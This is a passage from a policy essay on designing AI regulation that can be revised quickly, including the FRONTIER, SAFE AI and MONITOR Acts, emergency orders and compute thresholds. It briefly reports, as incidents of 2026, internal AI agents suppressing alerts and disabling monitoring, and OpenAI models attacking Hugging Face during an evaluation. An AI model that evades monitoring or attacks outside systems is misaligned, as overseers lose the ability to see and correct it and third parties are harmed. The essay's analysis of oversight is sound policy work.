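Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues that stopping the research is unwise and won't work. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST, the civilian standards agency, speaking publicly for the government. Silence also let rumours spread that AI had broken the internet's main encryption, and a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Experts told Geller that there was no evidence of such a break (*Cybersecurity experts urge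 calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

The NSA relied on a request because it lacked formal power, but the longest delay comes from replacing the encryption itself. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. If OpenAI and Anthropic meet their target, they will finish switching almost three years later, and many organisations have fewer engineers to do the work. Writing standards faster would not shorten that delay. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the problem the switch will fix until the government or the companies disclose which methods are weak.

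### Would faster rule-making have helped?

In the Medicare case, faster rule-making alone would have achieved almost nothing, because no Australian official knew of the breach until 11 September. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery would have required OpenAI to notify Australia by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A five-day limit would have required notice by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it was given. A staffed contact point for developers would also have saved part of the nine days that officials spent checking OpenAI's email and passing it on.

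Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. To do that, a government would need to require developers to monitor their agents and review the logs promptly. Monitoring also has limits. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Lawmakers can also act quickly but write the wrong rules. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to suspend their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. This addresses the kind of technical failure OpenAI had in September. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft dates from 13 July, before the attack was public,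 and requires reports only of a short list of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Because the attack began during an evaluation, the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

Speed still matters for correcting such definitions. California and the EU already had reporting duties in force, but had written them mainly for products on the market or for incidents that injure people. The events of 2026 happened largely inside companies and injured nobody. California's yearly review of SB 53 need not consider which incidents developers must report, so the legislature might have to notice that gap itself.

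To act on Astra and the encryption findings, officials would have needed legal power over unreleased models, which a legislature has to create before an emergency. Fast rule-making could have made up for the lack of that power only if a government could have agreed on it, drafted it and brought it into force within weeks. OpenAI paused in August because of a commitment it had made earlier, and the NSA got its response by asking for it.

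Four cases, all involving American companies, are too few to reliably estimate how much time each remedy would save. They also leave out every incident that no developer has found or disclosed, so they probably understate how much of the lag comes from governments not knowing about incidents.

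## Ways to make strict rules quick to revise

In several of the 2026 cases, officials lacked powers that a legislature would have had to create beforehand. A legislature can prepare by putting strict demands in a statute along with a quick way to update them. In the ageing model, a rule with an eightfold margin is never exposed under four-month doubling if the government resets it every six months. After a fourfold jump, the rule fails for two months, compared with 32 months if the government resets it every three years.

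| Design | What sets off a change | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent law | A measurement crosses a threshold in the statute | The legislature, in advance | Firms stay just below the threshold, or the measure stops tracking the danger |
| Fixed goal with adjustable details | An agency finds that its technical rules no longer meet the goal | The agency, within limits set by the statute | The agency writes the details late, or a court rejects them |
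| Temporary emergency power | An official finds an imminent danger | The official at first, then whoever must confirm the order | The order lapses before a permanent rule is ready |
| Advance approval of changes | A developer makes a change that it described beforehand | The regulator, when it approves the plan | The change has effects that nobody planned for |

### Contingent laws

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators pass laws now that impose duties only if AI develops in a certain way. A trigger imposes a duty once a set threshold is reached, while a sliding scale tightens it gradually. A decision tree prepares different laws for different outcomes. For example, a statute could restrict children's access to AI if it turns out to harm their education, and pay for more AI in schools if it turns out to help. Companies' voluntary frameworks already contain triggers, but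 Skladany considers these frameworks insufficient because they don't bind every developer and carry no penalties.

A contingent law can make a large safety margin cheaper for companies. If capability doubles every four months, a single rule needs a 512-fold margin to last three years. A contingent law could cover the same growth in three steps, each adequate for a further eightfold rise (8 × 8 × 8 = 512), and companies would bear only the cost of the current step. But its drafters would still have to judge today what would be adequate for systems 512 times as capable, and the law would automatically apply any mistake they made in the third step.

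The trigger also has to leave companies time to comply. If they need six months to prepare, capability will grow by a factor of 2.8 during that time. If a step is adequate for eightfold growth, the trigger for the next step must therefore come when capability has grown only 2.8-fold, because growth during the six months will bring the total to about eightfold.

Rules that change often can make the law hard to predict. Schrepel, who favours adaptive regulation, warns that if officials can modify rules at will, they may enforce them arbitrarily. Skladany replies that contingent laws would make the law more stable, because developers could read beforehand what each advance in AI would require of them. This is a good answer for contingent laws, but companies would still have to guess when a trigger will be reached.

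When an agency rewrites rules as it learns, the best protection is a published timetable with notice of each change. A generous margin leaves time for that notice. Suppose capability doubles every four months. Officials measure it, publish a new rule, give companies three months before the rule applies, and replace it six months after that. A rule with an eightfold margin would stay adequate for nine months after taking effect, so it lasts until it is replaced. A rule with a twofold margin is adequate for one month and falls short for the other five.

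### From a measurement to a legal duty

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. The July version uses a compute threshold as its trigger, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The total includes later substantial modifications as well as the original training run.

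Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together, the chips do about 6.9 × 10^23 useful operations a day.

| Day | What the developer is doing | Total operations | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Finishing the original training run | 6.9 × 10^25 | None yet |
| 145 | Improving the model substantially through reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^26 | The model crosses the threshold |
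| 150 | Releasing the model | 1.04 × 10^26 | The developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents |

The bill also covers a developer that has started training such a model, so a company that planned all 150 days would have duties before day 145. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion must hire a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate.

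The developer counts the operations used in training, because it holds the records of which chips ran and for how long. A company that stopped training on day 140 would have used 9.7 × 10^25 operations and could release its model without any of these duties. It could make up for the missing training by using more computation on each answer, which the total leaves out. It could also argue that a modification was not "substantial", a term the regulator would still have to define. A company that considered itself below the threshold would have no reason to register, so no auditor would check its arithmetic. The regulator could compare the company's figures with cloud companies' records only if it had the power to demand those records.

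Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the chip limits, so this kind of avoidance is a realistic danger. The July bill would make such avoidance hard to correct quickly. The regulator could release developers from the law by raising the thresholds by rule, but it would need Congress to lower them and bring more developers under the law.

A second trigger, based on capability, would catch some of the models that a compute threshold misses. Companies' own safety policies typically rely on capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A statute could use compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what their developers must do. It would also need to let officials test smaller models that seem dangerous. But METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so models might never trigger a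 legal threshold of 40 hours on that test, however capable they became.

#### Who supplies the evidence

Capability tests usually depend on the developer's cooperation and sometimes on its money. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Anthropic calls the proposals sensible. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks the company put its business interests first. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards and to require independent audits.

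A rule against paying for results is probably not enough, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client. In an experiment published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

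Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government would license the verification organisations and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on their independence, but each developer would still hire its own verifier. Assigning verifiers to developers at random and paying them centrally would answer much of the objection that developers could capture them, but would help less with tests that only the developer knows how to run.

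#### The cost to small firms

Frequent revision is hardest on small companies, which have fewer people to keep up with each change. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers protect them well. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have no duties unless it made very large modifications to that model, and a small developer of frontier models would mainly have to publish reports.

But a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's budget. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 150-day run in the example costs about $144 million. A company could do several such runs in three years, stay under $1 billion and never need a safety framework or an audit. The tiers therefore address the objection about cost but could let a dangerous model escape these requirements. Letting the regulator move a developer into a higher tier when its model performed dangerously in tests would reduce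 that risk without burdening every small firm.

### A fixed goal with adjustable details

Congress could also write a lasting goal into a statute and leave the methods to an agency. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The standard for reasonable steps would rise as safeguards improved, without a new vote. The EU's new ban on systems for making intimate images without consent works similarly.

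The weakness of this design is that a goal may have little effect until someone specifies the details. The EU postponed its high-risk duties largely for this reason. A statute could reduce this danger by including a fallback. For example, if the agency missed its deadline, developers would have to follow the industry's strictest published framework until the official rules were ready. Companies would then have less to gain from delay.

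#### Too few experts

Agencies may miss deadlines because they lack people who can write and check technical rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the July bill for neglecting the office that would carry it out.

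The usual reply is to rely on private expertise. Policy Gradients praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing outside verifiers to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, instead of fixing detailed standards in law. Specialists can update their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute, and the industry has more of them than the government does. But the licensing agency still needs enough experts of its own to tell good verifiers from bad ones, and it would be recruiting from the same small group of people as the verifiers.

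Money would help more directly. A forerunner of the bill, released in June, would have given the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Roll Call reports that the draft also offered higher pay for technical experts but would have ended the centre's authority after three years, which might have put off applicants. The staff shortage is the most serious practical objection to fast revision, because an understaffed agency that has to revise its rules every six months will probably copy the old text or accept whatever companies propose.

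#### Limits set by the courts

American courts also restrict how much Congress can leave to an agency. A statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. An agency that stretched an old statute to cover a new AI danger could easily lose in court.

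Congress can avoid much of this risk by granting the power explicitly. Since the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court has accepted laws whose effect depends on later events. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), it upheld a law that told the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from any country whose tariffs he found unfair. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld Congress's delegation of power over a telephone subsidy fund. A clear statute would therefore probably survive a similar challenge. But companies could still challenge each new rule under it, and a judge could suspend the rule for months while the technology kept changing.

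### Emergency orders that expire

An emergency power lets an official act before the evidence is complete, but only for a limited time. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

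The two orders together last 135 days, about as long as METR's doubling time for AI task length. The bill gives the regulator 180 days to write its first general rules. If a permanent rule for a new danger also took 180 days, the orders would expire 45 days before it was ready unless the secretary could justify a renewal.

Letting the secretary confirm his own order is convenient, but it is a weak check. Requiring Congress to confirm it would be a stronger one, but a deadlock would end the order even if the danger remained. A court is probably the better choice, because a judge has to rule one way or the other. Judges would need technical help, and much of the evidence would come from the developer or the agency.

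The definition of an emergency matters as much as the deadlines. The July bill sets the threshold for an emergency at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Medicare breach would almost certainly have fallen short of that. Astra's suspected ability to carry out critical hacking might have qualified, if officials had learned of it in time. The bill would also help officials learn of problems in time by requiring developers to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which California's law does not require. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the sponsors shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

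The emergency power would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from secret or improvised orders, but too narrow a definition could leave the government with less power than before.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA, which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, has another way to keep a strict rule from delaying every improvement. Many devices need its clearance or approval before they go on sale, and a significant change can require a new application. This works badly for AI software, which its makers may want to retrain every few months. A December 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how they could affect patients.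 It can then make those changes without applying again.

Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on brain scans. The regulator might approve a plan that lets the company retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in an agreed set of test images. If the company wants the software to find tumours as well, it needs a new approval. The safety standard stays the same, but one approval can cover several updates.

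This works because the software has one purpose and the test measures what matters for it. A general-purpose model can gain abilities that its developer did not intend and that no test in the plan covers. Advance approval would suit small updates to such a model, but a new training run would still need a full review. Regulators would also have to limit the total change allowed under one plan, since many small updates can add up to a very different system.

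### The bills before Congress

Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI by early December 2026: the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Targeted News Service dates the draft text of the SAFE AI Act to 2 December, and Schiff announced his bill a day later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties of the kinds it covered.

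| Bill | How strict it is | What officials could change or decide without a new vote |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Least strict: outside organisations verify developers' work, but there are no binding federal safety standards | In the July version, the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the rules for verifiers, and higher thresholds for coverage |
| MONITOR Act | Strict at release: a developer needs approval for each advanced model, with outside organisations doing the checking | Whether to approve each model |
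| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Strictest: models must meet government standards, and government evaluators work inside the companies | Safety standards, required levels of human oversight, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Licensing under the MONITOR Act could be both strict and quick to revise, because the regulator could apply what it learned from one model to the next. But a slow regulator would create a queue, as the FAA did with drone waivers. Approval before release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside a company, and most of the 2026 incidents involved internal models. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use. Its evaluators would see problems early, but officials who work inside a company for years may come to share its outlook.

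The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This liability rule goes out of date slowly because it depends on the harm, not on how the model was built. But it compensates victims only after they are harmed, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth.

#### Limits on capability growth

The SAFE AI Act's most unusual provision would let CAISI require developers to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on inputs such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues think this provision and the oversight requirement could together amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

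A growth limit keeps each version of a rule adequate for longer, whereas every other design in this section shortens the time between revisions. With four-month doubling, a margin of 2.8 lasts six months. If CAISI held growth to one doubling every eight months, the same margin would last a year. If CAISI also adjusted the limit as evidence came in, the limit would resemble the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

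It would also be the hardest provision to enforce. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but better algorithms let developers get more from the same amount. Capability is closer to what matters, but the most capable models are starting to exceed what the tests can measure. CAISI could limit both and investigate when a developer breaches either limit. An American limit would not bind developers abroad, so its drawbacks would depend partly on how close they were to American developers.

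#### When the duties would begin

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs as saying the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes". The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about four times in that period. If a rule set on the day of enactment allowed for an eightfold increase in task length, AI would reach that limit after 13 months, before the rule took effect. CAISI could avoid this by setting the standards shortly before they took effect, but companies would then have less time to prepare.

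The July FRONTIER Act proposed a quicker schedule, with 180 days for its three main sets of rules. Its sponsors took only seven weeks to turn the June draft into a bill. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and agencies can miss statutory deadlines.

Congress could start the duties at different times. The largest developers already have to report incidents in California, so a federal reporting duty would take them little preparation and could begin within weeks of enactment. Safety standards and licences need tests and trained evaluators, and starting them before those exist could lead to a postponement like the EU's recent one.
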